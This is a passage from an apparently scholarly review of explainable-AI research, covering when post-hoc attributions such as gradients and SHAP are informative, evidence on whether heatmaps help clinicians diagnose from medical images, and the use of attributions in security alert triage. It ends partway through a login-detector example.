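Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, do not fix a question in advance. They ask whether an explanation tells its reader anything substantial about the model beyond the prediction itself. The reader starts with a set of models that could be in use, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction for an input x₀ leaves a smaller set P, the models that make this prediction. Learning the explanation leaves a set E, the models in P that also have this explanation. The explanation is informative if

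R(E) < R(P),

where R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

To compute R, draw n inputs and toss a coin for each to label it +1 or −1. Then choose the function g in the set that matches the labels best. The complexity is the average result over many draws and tosses:

R = average of [ max over g of (1/n) × Σ σᵢg(xᵢ) ],

where σᵢ is the random label of input xᵢ. Take functions with values between −1 and 1, and two inputs. A set that contains a single function has a complexity of 0, because its matches and mismatches cancel out on average. A set with two constant functions, +1 and −1, fits the labels perfectly when both are the same and scores 0 when they differ, so its complexity is 0.5. A set that can take any values at any inputs always fits perfectly and has a complexity of 1. An informative explanation lowers this number, which means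 that it rules out some patterns of behaviour on other inputs.

This requirement is stricter than faithfulness. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but leaves E equal to P. Ruling out a few models is not enough either. A decision tree is flat between its splits, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is 0 at x₀ excludes only trees that split exactly there, and the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as before.

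#### Gradients

For a linear model, the gradient is highly informative because the score and the gradient at one input determine the whole model. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is not informative at all for the class of all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1. Any function in this class that fits the random labels can be changed in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ so that it has the required gradient there and keeps its values at the sampled inputs. Functions with the required gradient can therefore fit random labels as well as functions without it.

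Even an almost linear model can have this problem. The function

f(x) = 2x + 0.001 × sin(1,000,000x)

never differs from 2x by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between −998 and 1,002. The gradient at one point reveals nothing about the trend. Smilkov and colleagues saw similar swings in a real image network.

Gradients become informative if the function is smooth enough that its gradient has a limited size and changes between any two inputs by at most β times the distance between them. Limiting the gradient's size alone is not enough. The second limit matters because it bounds the error of the linear approximation, which is at most βh²/2 for a step of length h. If the slope is 3 and the step is 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.3. The error is at most 0.05 when β = 10, so the score must rise, but it could be as large as 5 when β = 1,000, so the score could rise or fall. The gradient is informative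 under the theorem in both cases, and Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet measure how informative an explanation is.

#### SHAP and other explanations

SHAP with marginal replacement is uninformative over the class of all decision trees, even though it uses the model's behaviour far from x₀. Its values at x₀ depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous measurements, almost no other patient shares a value exactly. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put each patient who shares none in a tiny region of their own and give them any score, without changing the average or the SHAP values at x₀.

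The same holds for models that add up one deep tree per feature, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models. If the tree's output can jump between blood pressures of 140 and 141, knowing what 140 contributed does not tell us what 141 would contribute.

A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ regions, and a tree that uses all of them to fit random labels cannot also keep its average at the value the SHAP values imply. SHAP is therefore informative over trees with a known limit on depth. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 regions, but a tree of depth 20 can have over a million, and at that depth the SHAP values for one patient seem unlikely to reveal much about the others.

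Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for two other types of explanation. Anchors are rules that describe a group of similar inputs, most of which receive the same class.

| Explanation | Uninformative over | Becomes informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | The gradient's size and rate of change are limited, or the explanation covers a neighbourhood |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | The depth has a known limit |
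| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | The depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual (any input of another class) | Continuous functions and trees of any depth | The depth has a known limit, or no closer counterfactual exists |

An anchor without exceptions gives the class of every input that fits its rule, and a closest possible counterfactual shows that no nearer input has a different class. Both are informative even for very complex models, because each describes a whole region of inputs. Practical software rarely provides either. It usually searches for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest.

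The paper deals with tabular data and does not study images specifically, though it states that the results also apply to them. A later listing has a different title, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which fits the results better because explanations that cover a region can be informative about functions that are not simple.

### A shortcut with a SHAP value of zero

SHAP can fail even for simple models when some combinations of features never occur. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature can have a SHAP value of 0 for every possible case in the data although the model depends on it. A small example of this kind has four clinics and four X-ray scanners. Each clinic uses two of the scanners, and the eight combinations that occur are equally common. The table gives the model's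 scores, with brackets around those for combinations that never occur:

| Scanner | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 | Clinic 3 | Clinic 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0.8) | (0.8) |
| B | (0.2) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.2) |
| C | (0.8) | (0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.6 | (0.2) | (0.2) | 0.6 |

For real patients, the score depends only on the scanner and is 0.4 with A or C and 0.6 with B or D. Marginal replacement also uses the scores in brackets. For a patient scanned with A at clinic 1, adding the scanner first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.6, and adding it second lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4. The two effects cancel, so the scanner gets 0 and the clinic gets the whole difference of −0.1. The scanner also gets 0 for every other real patient, so an auditor looking for shortcuts would miss it, even though it alone determines these patients' scores.

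Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the auditor also computes SHAP values for the impossible combinations, which can be done by first shuffling each column of the data separately. The scanner would then get a value of 0.2 for a patient with scanner A at clinic 3. Conditional replacement would also reveal the scanner's influence in this example, because it does not use the scores in brackets.

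### Limits that concern retraining and recourse

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study how a ranking of features changes when a developer retrains a model with a different random seed. If two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, one trained model may rely more on the first and the next on the second. They prove that a ranking that stays the same must then be wrong about one of the models unless it ranks the two features as tied, and they verified the proof with the proof checker Lean. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

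They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting ties where the order is unclear. This suits a scientist who wants to know which features matter in general. But an applicant refused by one model needs to know what that model used, and that model's feature ranking may be correct even if another model would have a different one.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved that no single attribution method can always point users towards a change that would help them and also be robust, meaning that similar people get similar attributions. Suppose a model refuses everyone with a value between −1 and 1, and nobody can change their value by more than 1. Someone at −0.1 can only succeed by going down, and someone at 0.1 only by going up. An attribution that changes gradually from negative to positive must be 0 somewhere in between, where it gives no direction to a person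 who could have succeeded. One solution suggested by the proof is to let the method return several attributions, such as one for each direction.

*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) examines explanations that name a part of the input that guarantees the class, whatever else the input contains. For data that can always grow, such as text and graphs, some tasks have no such explanations. For example, if a detector flags files in which suspicious instructions outnumber harmless ones, no fragment guarantees an alarm, because an attacker can add more harmless instructions. A weaker requirement is that the class stay the same when other parts of the original input are deleted. This can always be met, but for some tasks the resulting explanations reveal nothing about the classifier.

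### How far the theorems reach

The results on SHAP, integrated gradients and gradients concern broad classes of models. Sensitivity and specificity are minimums over a whole class, so they could add up to 1 or less even for a test that is right about nearly every network anyone trains. Likewise, "uninformative over all differentiable functions" applies to a reader who knows only that the model is differentiable. Training may produce functions that are much more regular than these classes require. Günther and colleagues cite Srinivas and colleagues and Serrurier and colleagues, who built accurate image classifiers with low curvature.

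Not every network is smooth, however. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, so unless it is linear, its gradient jumps somewhere and no finite β holds everywhere. The login alarm has such an edge where its score reaches the cap. A developer who wants to rely on smoothness therefore has to measure it for their own network, at least around the inputs that matter.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows that the misleading SHAP rankings described earlier also occur in regression models, even smooth ones. An explanation can therefore be informative in Günther and colleagues' sense and still mislead a reader about which feature mattered.

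One could reply that a local explanation only has to account for one decision, not reveal the rest of the model. The value of 0.2 in the laboratory example would then be correct, since the patient's score is 0.2 above average. Günther and colleagues respond that attribution methods themselves probe the model at other inputs, so their results should be consistent with its behaviour there. I think a stronger response is that users want to know things that such an explanation does not contain. A doctor who asks why a score is high usually also wants to know what would happen if the laboratory value changed.

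*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* calls the demand for flawless methods "explainability perfectionism" and treats most criticisms as guidance for research. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that developers can check attributions by comparing several methods and several trained models. But for models A, B and C, SHAP and integrated gradients both show the laboratory value counting in favour of a high score, and we can't tell from this agreement what happens at level 4. Changing the input and running the model again is a much more useful check.

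### What a developer would have to disclose

According to Günther and colleagues, a developer can make an attribution informative by disclosing either a property of the model, such as a limit on its depth or curvature, or the region in which the explanation holds. For gradients, the second option means reporting a radius r and a number δ such that, for any two inputs x and y within r of x₀,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ δ × ‖x − y‖.

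They prove that such a gradient is informative for every differentiable function whose gradient has a limited size. For the alarm at (1, 1), the gradient is 0 for both signs, and the nearest point at which the score starts to drop is about 0.71 away. The developer could therefore add that the gradient is 0 at every login within a distance of 0.7. The analyst would then know that weakening both signs to 0.6 would not change the score, but would still not know which sign set off the alarm.

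Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, turn this idea into a document for users. In their medical example, a model predicts heart disease. Age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient, and most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1. The values rise with age in a plot of many patients, which could mislead a doctor into concluding that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he or she were older. In one of their examples, increasing the age lowers the predicted risk, because the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, also change and the total falls.

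The doctor's conclusion is valid only if the model is additive, that is, a sum of functions of single features. Few models are additive everywhere, but many may be approximately additive among similar patients. The developer can check this by measuring how much each feature's SHAP value varies among those patients who have the same value for that feature. If this variance is at most ε on average for each of d features, an additive model can reproduce the similar patients' scores with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which means a typical error of up to 0.1 in the score.

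The card plots SHAP values against age for the patient's 50 nearest neighbours. The software also varies each neighbour's age, records how the prediction changes, and draws the largest and smallest changes as two dotted lines. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as the approximate effect of age. If they are far apart, the card carries a warning against this reading. Sarpong and Commey's checklist already includes a measure of stability, but a card applies to the individual patient and shows the doctor which conclusions are safe. Its authors have not yet tested whether doctors understand it.

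A developer can automate the many extra model runs needed to produce a card, but checking the card from outside is harder. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied auditors who see only decisions and their explanations and look for inconsistencies between them. An auditor needs several cases from the same small region to find an inconsistency. If an explanation covers only one patient in a million, a random sample of 10,000 patients will probably contain nobody else to compare. According to a report of a 2023 talk, *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it*, a company that refuses a loan has little reason to reveal its actual grounds. When the developer's interests conflict with the user's, the auditor therefore needs access to the model to confirm the size of the region and the stated limits.

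## What do heatmaps show in medical diagnosis, and do they help clinicians?

In medicine, researchers use heatmaps to look for faults in a classifier, and clinicians use them to decide whether to believe a single output. Researchers have the easier task because they can compare hundreds of maps, alter images, retrain the network and run further tests, while a clinician usually has one map and little time.

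### How researchers found shortcuts in X-ray classifiers

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet, the pneumonia classifier of Rajpurkar and colleagues, and tested it on patients from hospitals outside its training data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

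A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on Mount Sinai patients alone (0.805) and on NIH patients alone (0.733). It did better on the combined set because knowing where an X-ray came from helped predict pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

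The group then trained a network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Next, they built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the classifier did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new X-rays from the two training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the classifier did better on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but not on those from Indiana. This experiment is the strongest evidence for the shortcut because the researchers controlled the difference in pneumonia rates.

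Heatmaps played a small part in this work. The group drew class activation maps, the technique that Grad-CAM generalises, for 100 NIH X-rays to see which of 49 regions in each image helped a network recognise the hospital. Some maps highlighted the laterality label, which marks the left or right side of the body. But so many regions counted as evidence for the hospital that the group had to subtract the average value before the label stood out. The maps also explained the network that recognised hospitals, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia, so they showed only what a pneumonia classifier could have used. The tests in Indiana and with altered pneumonia rates showed the effect on diagnosis.

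Heatmaps contributed more to research on COVID-19. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks that detect the disease on chest X-rays. The training data made a shortcut likely. X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers first tested the models on new datasets and saw performance drop, which suggested a shortcut but did not identify it. They then looked for it by using heatmaps, by generating altered X-rays with software, and by editing images by hand.

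Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope. Many highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the collections, or arrows and other annotations that appeared in only one collection. This helped, because a researcher who knew only that performance had dropped might never have thought to test for arrows. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science department, announced that the models had ignored clinically significant signs in favour of features such as text markers.

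Other highlighted areas were harder to interpret, including the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues thought these highlights probably reflected differences in how the patients were positioned. A heatmap cannot confirm this, because it shows which places affected the score but not what about them did. A bright diaphragm could mean the network responded to the patient's posture or to a sign of disease at the base of the lungs. To find out which, a researcher has to change one of the two in the image and run the network again.

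In both investigations, the drop in performance on outside data revealed the problem, and heatmaps helped explain it. This is one reason some researchers would rather demand thorough validation than explanations. A hospital that had looked at a handful of heatmaps alone might have seen only reassuring ones.

### When the heatmap misses the disease

A radiologist will naturally compare a heatmap with where the disease appears to be. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how well the two match. They used 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients and ten findings, from fluid around the lungs to devices such as pacemakers. They left out pneumonia because doctors do not diagnose it from the X-ray alone. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for each finding, and three others outlined the same findings to show how closely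 one expert matches another. The networks had learned only from labels listing the findings in each X-ray, not from outlines.

The group tested Grad-CAM, two related methods (Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM), integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Software turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold. The first score was overlap, the area shared by the heatmap outline and the reference outline divided by the total area they cover together. If a lesion covers 100 pixels and the heatmap highlights 300, including the whole lesion, the overlap is 100/300, or 0.33. The second score was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the brightest point of the heatmap lies inside the reference outline. The two scores can differ greatly. In one X-ray with fluid around the lungs, the overlap was only 0.078, but the brightest point was inside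 the reference outline.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower and its hit rate 65.9% lower. The network was excellent at identifying implanted devices, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap overlap was only 0.163 and the heatmap's brightest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. The radiologists' hit rate was above 90%.

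Heatmaps did worse than radiologists on average in the study, but not for every finding. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reported that heatmaps "consistently underperformed" radiologists, but Grad-CAM's overlap was significantly better than the radiologists' for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation, it was 56.1% better. Radiologists also disagree about where a finding ends. Their highest average overlap with the reference was 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

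Grad-CAM was least accurate at locating small, elongated or irregularly shaped findings, and when an X-ray contained several lesions, it often merged them into one large area. Saporta and colleagues suspect that its coarse grid is the cause. On a typical X-ray, 2,000 pixels wide, each cell of the 14 by 14 grid covers about 143 by 143 pixels, so a small nodule can fit inside a single cell. Radiologists are more likely to overlook a small nodule than an enlarged heart, so the heatmap is least accurate for the findings they most need help to spot.

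The overlap tended to be better when the network was more confident, and the group suggests heatmaps may be safer to use in those cases, but the correlation across all findings was weak, at 0.285. The analysis also included false alarms, where there is no disease for the heatmap to overlap with, so part of the correlation may arise only because confident predictions are more often right.

#### A faithful picture of a bad model

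A heatmap that misses the lesion is not necessarily a bad explanation. Suppose a network recognises lung lesions by the marker that one cancer clinic puts on its X-rays. A faithful heatmap would highlight the marker and have an overlap of 0 with the lesion. A program that ignored the network and always highlighted the middle of the lungs would score better. There are four possible combinations:

| | Heatmap reflects the network | Heatmap does not reflect the network |
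|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the lesion | Lesion highlighted | Anything may be highlighted |
| Network relies on a shortcut | Shortcut highlighted | Anything may be highlighted, including the lesion |

Saporta and colleagues point out that three of these combinations can produce a poor overlap, so nobody can tell from the overlap alone whether the network, the attribution method or both are at fault. Their main comparison counted only X-rays in which the network correctly detected the finding, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a network can be right for the wrong reason. They worry most that a hospital might reject a good network because of a bad heatmap. The reverse mistake could be worse for patients. If a network relies on a shortcut but its heatmap happens to highlight the lesion, the network appears sound until clinicians use it on patients for whom the shortcut fails.

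Researchers still often treat a well-placed heatmap as proof of what a model relied on. *FLIFuse* (2026) presents Grad-CAM maps for sample X-rays from a pneumonia classifier, and treats the match between the bright areas and the typical signs of viral and bacterial pneumonia as a demonstration that the model is interpretable. Without a test such as randomising the weights or hiding the highlighted area, the maps do not show what the network relied on. Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, are more careful and present their Grad-CAM maps as illustrations rather than causal explanations. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe the maps as a way to verify that the model looks at biologically relevant features.

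### Do clinicians diagnose better with explanations?

An imperfect heatmap might still help a clinician, for instance by prompting a second look at an area it highlights. Only an experiment with clinicians can show whether it does, and the experiment has to separate the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the model's prediction.

One such experiment ran in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Each participant first judged two cases without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 231 participants to see a model's predictions alone and 226 to see predictions with image-based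 explanations. Both groups saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with systematically biased predictions.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 |

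The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. The last two rows of the table matter most because regulatory guidance had recommended explanations partly to limit the damage from a model's errors. With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (the figures in the table differ slightly because of rounding), but this difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the experiment does not prove that explanations are useless against bias, but it makes it very unlikely that they could have undone the whole loss of 11.3 points.

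When the model was sound, the explanations appeared to add 1.5 points. The improvement over the baseline was significant both without explanations (confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2 points) and with them (2.0 to 6.9 points), but the intervals overlap considerably, so the extra gain is uncertain. The participants also judged written cases rather than their own patients.

#### What the reviews found

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging models. Attributions were by far the most common type, used in 37 studies. Clinicians generally liked the explanations. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and in 20 of 22 studies clinicians found the explanations useful for their work.

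The review's count makes the effect on decisions look clearer than it is. Of 34 studies that measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported a benefit, but that total covers every type of explanation and includes some gains that came from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. In one study counted as showing a benefit, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three stages. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points gained, and the 0.8 points added by the map were not statistically significant. When the map led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

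Other studies that compared predictions with and without maps were no more encouraging. Adding saliency maps to the predictions did not make 16 orthopaedists more accurate. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, 28 clinicians were most accurate with the simplest AI output. Adding maps of the tumour's location and further detail reduced their accuracy and made the output harder to understand.

Four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real clinical settings. In one, 45 emergency physicians used an accurate COVID-19 classifier with Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays, but did not change their diagnoses. Another, at three centres, reported a significant improvement, but the review gives no separate figure for the heatmaps' contribution. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients fared better.

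Most of these studies are also small. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues considered only eight of the studies to have a low risk of bias. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, required at least 30 participants and found 13 studies that tested whether explanations affected performance. Performance improved in five (38%), did not change in six and got worse in two. In the other review, the success rate was 68%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Jackson and colleagues included tasks without images, but the difference is what one would expect if small studies with weak controls exaggerate the benefit.

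### Can a heatmap warn a clinician about a wrong output?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. In principle, a heatmap could reduce this bias. If the software reports pneumonia but the heatmap highlights a marker in the corner of the X-ray, a radiologist has an obvious reason to reject the output. But a heatmap could also make the bias worse, because a bright patch over a healthy lung can look like evidence of pneumonia.

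Experiments disagree on whether explanations help clinicians recognize incorrect AI advice. Jackson and colleagues report two studies in which clinicians trusted or understood the AI less when it explained incorrect advice, which is the desired response, and three in which explanations made clinicians more likely to follow incorrect advice. Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that measured safety directly. Only two reported an improvement, and both used explanations designed to make clinicians reconsider. In one of the other four, ten clinicians agreed with the AI 86% of the time, even on cases deliberately misclassified for the study. It made no difference whether the explanation used SHAP or another format.

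A larger experiment suggests that better attribution methods alone would not solve this. Ninety-two radiologists made 2,760 decisions with explanations that the researchers had designed by hand rather than computed from a model. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions. One possible reason is that clinicians may easily miss a warning in a heatmap. In an eye-tracking study, physicians looked at saliency explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

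Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, deliberately tested a classifier that worked badly. It had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 arm and hand examinations from an Australian hospital. Since 12 showed no injury or disease, a program that called every patient healthy would have been just as accurate. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each examined three cases, first without help, then with a heatmap, and finally with the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence.

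On cases with an injury or disease, average accuracy was 65.9% without help, 57.6% after the heatmap and 72.4% after the verdict. The drop after the heatmap was statistically significant and came mostly from the students, whose accuracy fell from 63.3% to 50.7%. The qualified radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.4% to 64.5%. Students also reported changing their minds after seeing the heatmap in 23.5% of responses, compared with 14.3% for the radiographers. Less experienced readers, who might seem to need the most help, may therefore be the most likely to be misled by heatmaps.

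The study has clear weaknesses. Participants saw the heatmap before they knew the classifier's verdict, so they had to guess whether a bright area meant "injury here" or merely "examined here". In a hospital, the heatmap and verdict would normally appear together. Many participants also took part on their phones, which probably contributed to their low accuracy. Across all cases, the heatmap barely changed accuracy (52.2% before and 52.8% after). Seeing the verdict raised accuracy from 49.2% to 62.6% when the classifier was right and lowered it from 62.3% to 57.5% when it was wrong. Seeing the heatmap first had given participants a chance to notice the classifier's errors, but it did not prevent this drop in accuracy.

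### A study with a large gain

Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, report a much better result. Three radiologists looked for lung cancer in 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, cutting errors from about 30 to about one, and they took about 25% less time.

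The study's design leaves open other explanations for the improvement. The radiologists always read the images without the heatmap first, and having already seen every image could alone have made them faster and more accurate in the second reading. The 912 images came from 24 patients, with 38 images each, and all of a patient's images had the same label. A radiologist who recognised a patient in the second reading could therefore have corrected many answers at once.

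The radiologists also never saw the prediction without a heatmap. The network was about 99% accurate on these images, so anyone who could work out its prediction from the heatmap could reach nearly 99% by copying it. Among the neurosurgeons, who did see the prediction in a separate stage, most of the gain came from the prediction. The network was so rarely wrong that there was also almost no opportunity to observe automation bias. Three radiologists did very well on a second reading with heatmaps, but the study cannot show how much the heatmaps contributed.

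A convincing test would randomly assign readers to work without AI, with predictions alone, or with predictions and heatmaps. It would also include enough incorrect predictions to measure how often readers followed them. The experiment with 457 clinicians came closest to this design, and its results were much more modest.

### How much clinicians differ

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Each assessed 65 images in three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's prediction, and 14.3 days with both the prediction and an explanation. Only the improvement from adding the prediction was statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have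 been more accurate on average if they had always copied its prediction. These averages can hide opposite effects on different participants.

The explanations combined heatmaps with examples from the training data. The model compared parts of the new image with parts of its training images, and the software displayed the matches. A user could therefore see a similar fetus of known age as well as a highlighted area.

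Individual responses varied widely. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing the explanations and 98% after, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time in both stages. With explanations, some participants' estimates became more accurate and others' less accurate. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them had generally improved (the correlation between this rating and the change in error was −0.74). Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, but with only ten participants, the study could easily have missed such a link. For now, a hospital has no good way of deciding which staff should see explanations.

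Participants' confidence rose slightly when the explanations appeared, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but their trust in the model, if anything, fell. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some participants lost trust because the model's way of judging age did not match their own. Losing trust could be a good thing if a model's reasoning is poor, but this model was more accurate than the participants. Their average agreement that they would be comfortable using such software in their own practice also fell during the study, from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

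Participants performed slightly better on average with explanations than with predictions alone in this study, in the neurosurgeon study, and in the study of 457 clinicians when the model was sound. Explanations may therefore have a small benefit that these experiments could not confirm. However, participants in the first two studies always saw the explanations last, so practice may account for the improvement there.

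### Explanations that make clinicians compare

The results may also depend on the type of explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe three small studies with radiologists on prostate scans. In one, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. A companion study found that such maps did not improve lesion detection. In the third, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on medical concepts, and their understanding, trust and scoring of the scans improved. The studies differed in other ways too, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason for the different results.

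Explanations based on examples have also had encouraging results. In an experiment with 118 people, counterfactual images led to better understanding and more trust than LIME or relevance-propagation maps. But the participants were not medical experts, and more trust is an improvement only if the classifier is reliable. The software that generates counterfactual images may also produce medically unrealistic ones.

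Two of the designs aimed to reduce automation bias. One showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and made their trust better match the AI's reliability. Ud Din and colleagues think such explanations work because clinicians have to weigh alternatives, whereas they can look at a heatmap passively. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the two studies had only 26 participants in total, so it needs testing in much larger trials.

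## What do attributions show in security monitoring?

In security, the evidence a decision needs depends on its effect on people. An analyst in a security operations centre who closes an alert as harmless should be able to give a colleague the reason, because if the analyst is wrong, the attack will continue. Analysts make this decision often. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found in *99% False Positives* that security tools raise many false alarms, which staff must check by hand. Isolating a machine from the network interrupts somebody's work, so the analyst needs evidence that an attack is likely and that this is the right machine. A police officer who stops a person because of a face match may have to justify the stop in court, with reasons specific to that person rather than ones that fit anyone who looks similar. An attribution explains only why a classifier gave its score, which is at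 most one part of that justification.

### Features that nobody can see

A radiologist can see at once whether a heatmap highlights a lung or a marker, but security classifiers use features that are harder to interpret, such as bytes, system calls (requests that a program makes to the operating system) and network traffic statistics. On its own, an attribution of +0.12 for byte 48,213 gives an analyst no reason to act. A ranked list of features helps only if the analyst can trace each one back to an event, such as a login or a program opening a file.

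*KiloGrams* (2019) describes malware classifiers that use long byte sequences as features. Analysts usually needed a few minutes to work out what a single feature represented, so a list of ten could take half an hour. When they couldn't work it out, they became frustrated, which slowed adoption of the software. One predictive feature turned out to be an icon that several malicious programs shared. An attribution to the icon would be faithful but would not tell the analyst what the program does.

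Even a clearly named feature needs interpretation. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection, points out that SHAP and LIME describe associations within the model. They do not establish that a feature caused anything or that it has the security meaning its name suggests.

One solution is to build the explanation from logged events. *PROVEX* (2025) explains alerts from a detector that analyses which programs started other programs, opened files or made connections. In its example, a web server started a command shell, which it had never done before. The shell then read the system's list of user accounts and connected to an outside address. An analyst can look up all three events. However, the evidence that this helps is the developers' own analysis and feedback from their peers.

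### One alert, from log to decision

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, give a short log of a user connecting to a company's network from outside:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:05:31 | Login as jsmith from 198.51.100.23 fails |
| 14:05:45 | Login as jsmith from 198.51.100.23 fails |
| 14:06:15 | Login as jsmith from 198.51.100.23 succeeds |
| 14:07:00 | 10 MB transfer from 198.51.100.23 to 10.0.0.72 |
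| 14:08:10 | 50 MB transfer from 198.51.100.23 to 10.0.0.72 |

A program has to turn these entries into features before a classifier can use them. Suppose a simple detector has three. F is the number of failed logins just before the successful one, N is 1 if the user has never logged in from this address, and T is 1 if a transfer of at least 50 MB follows. Its score is

0.05 + 0.05F + 0.2N + 0.6NT,

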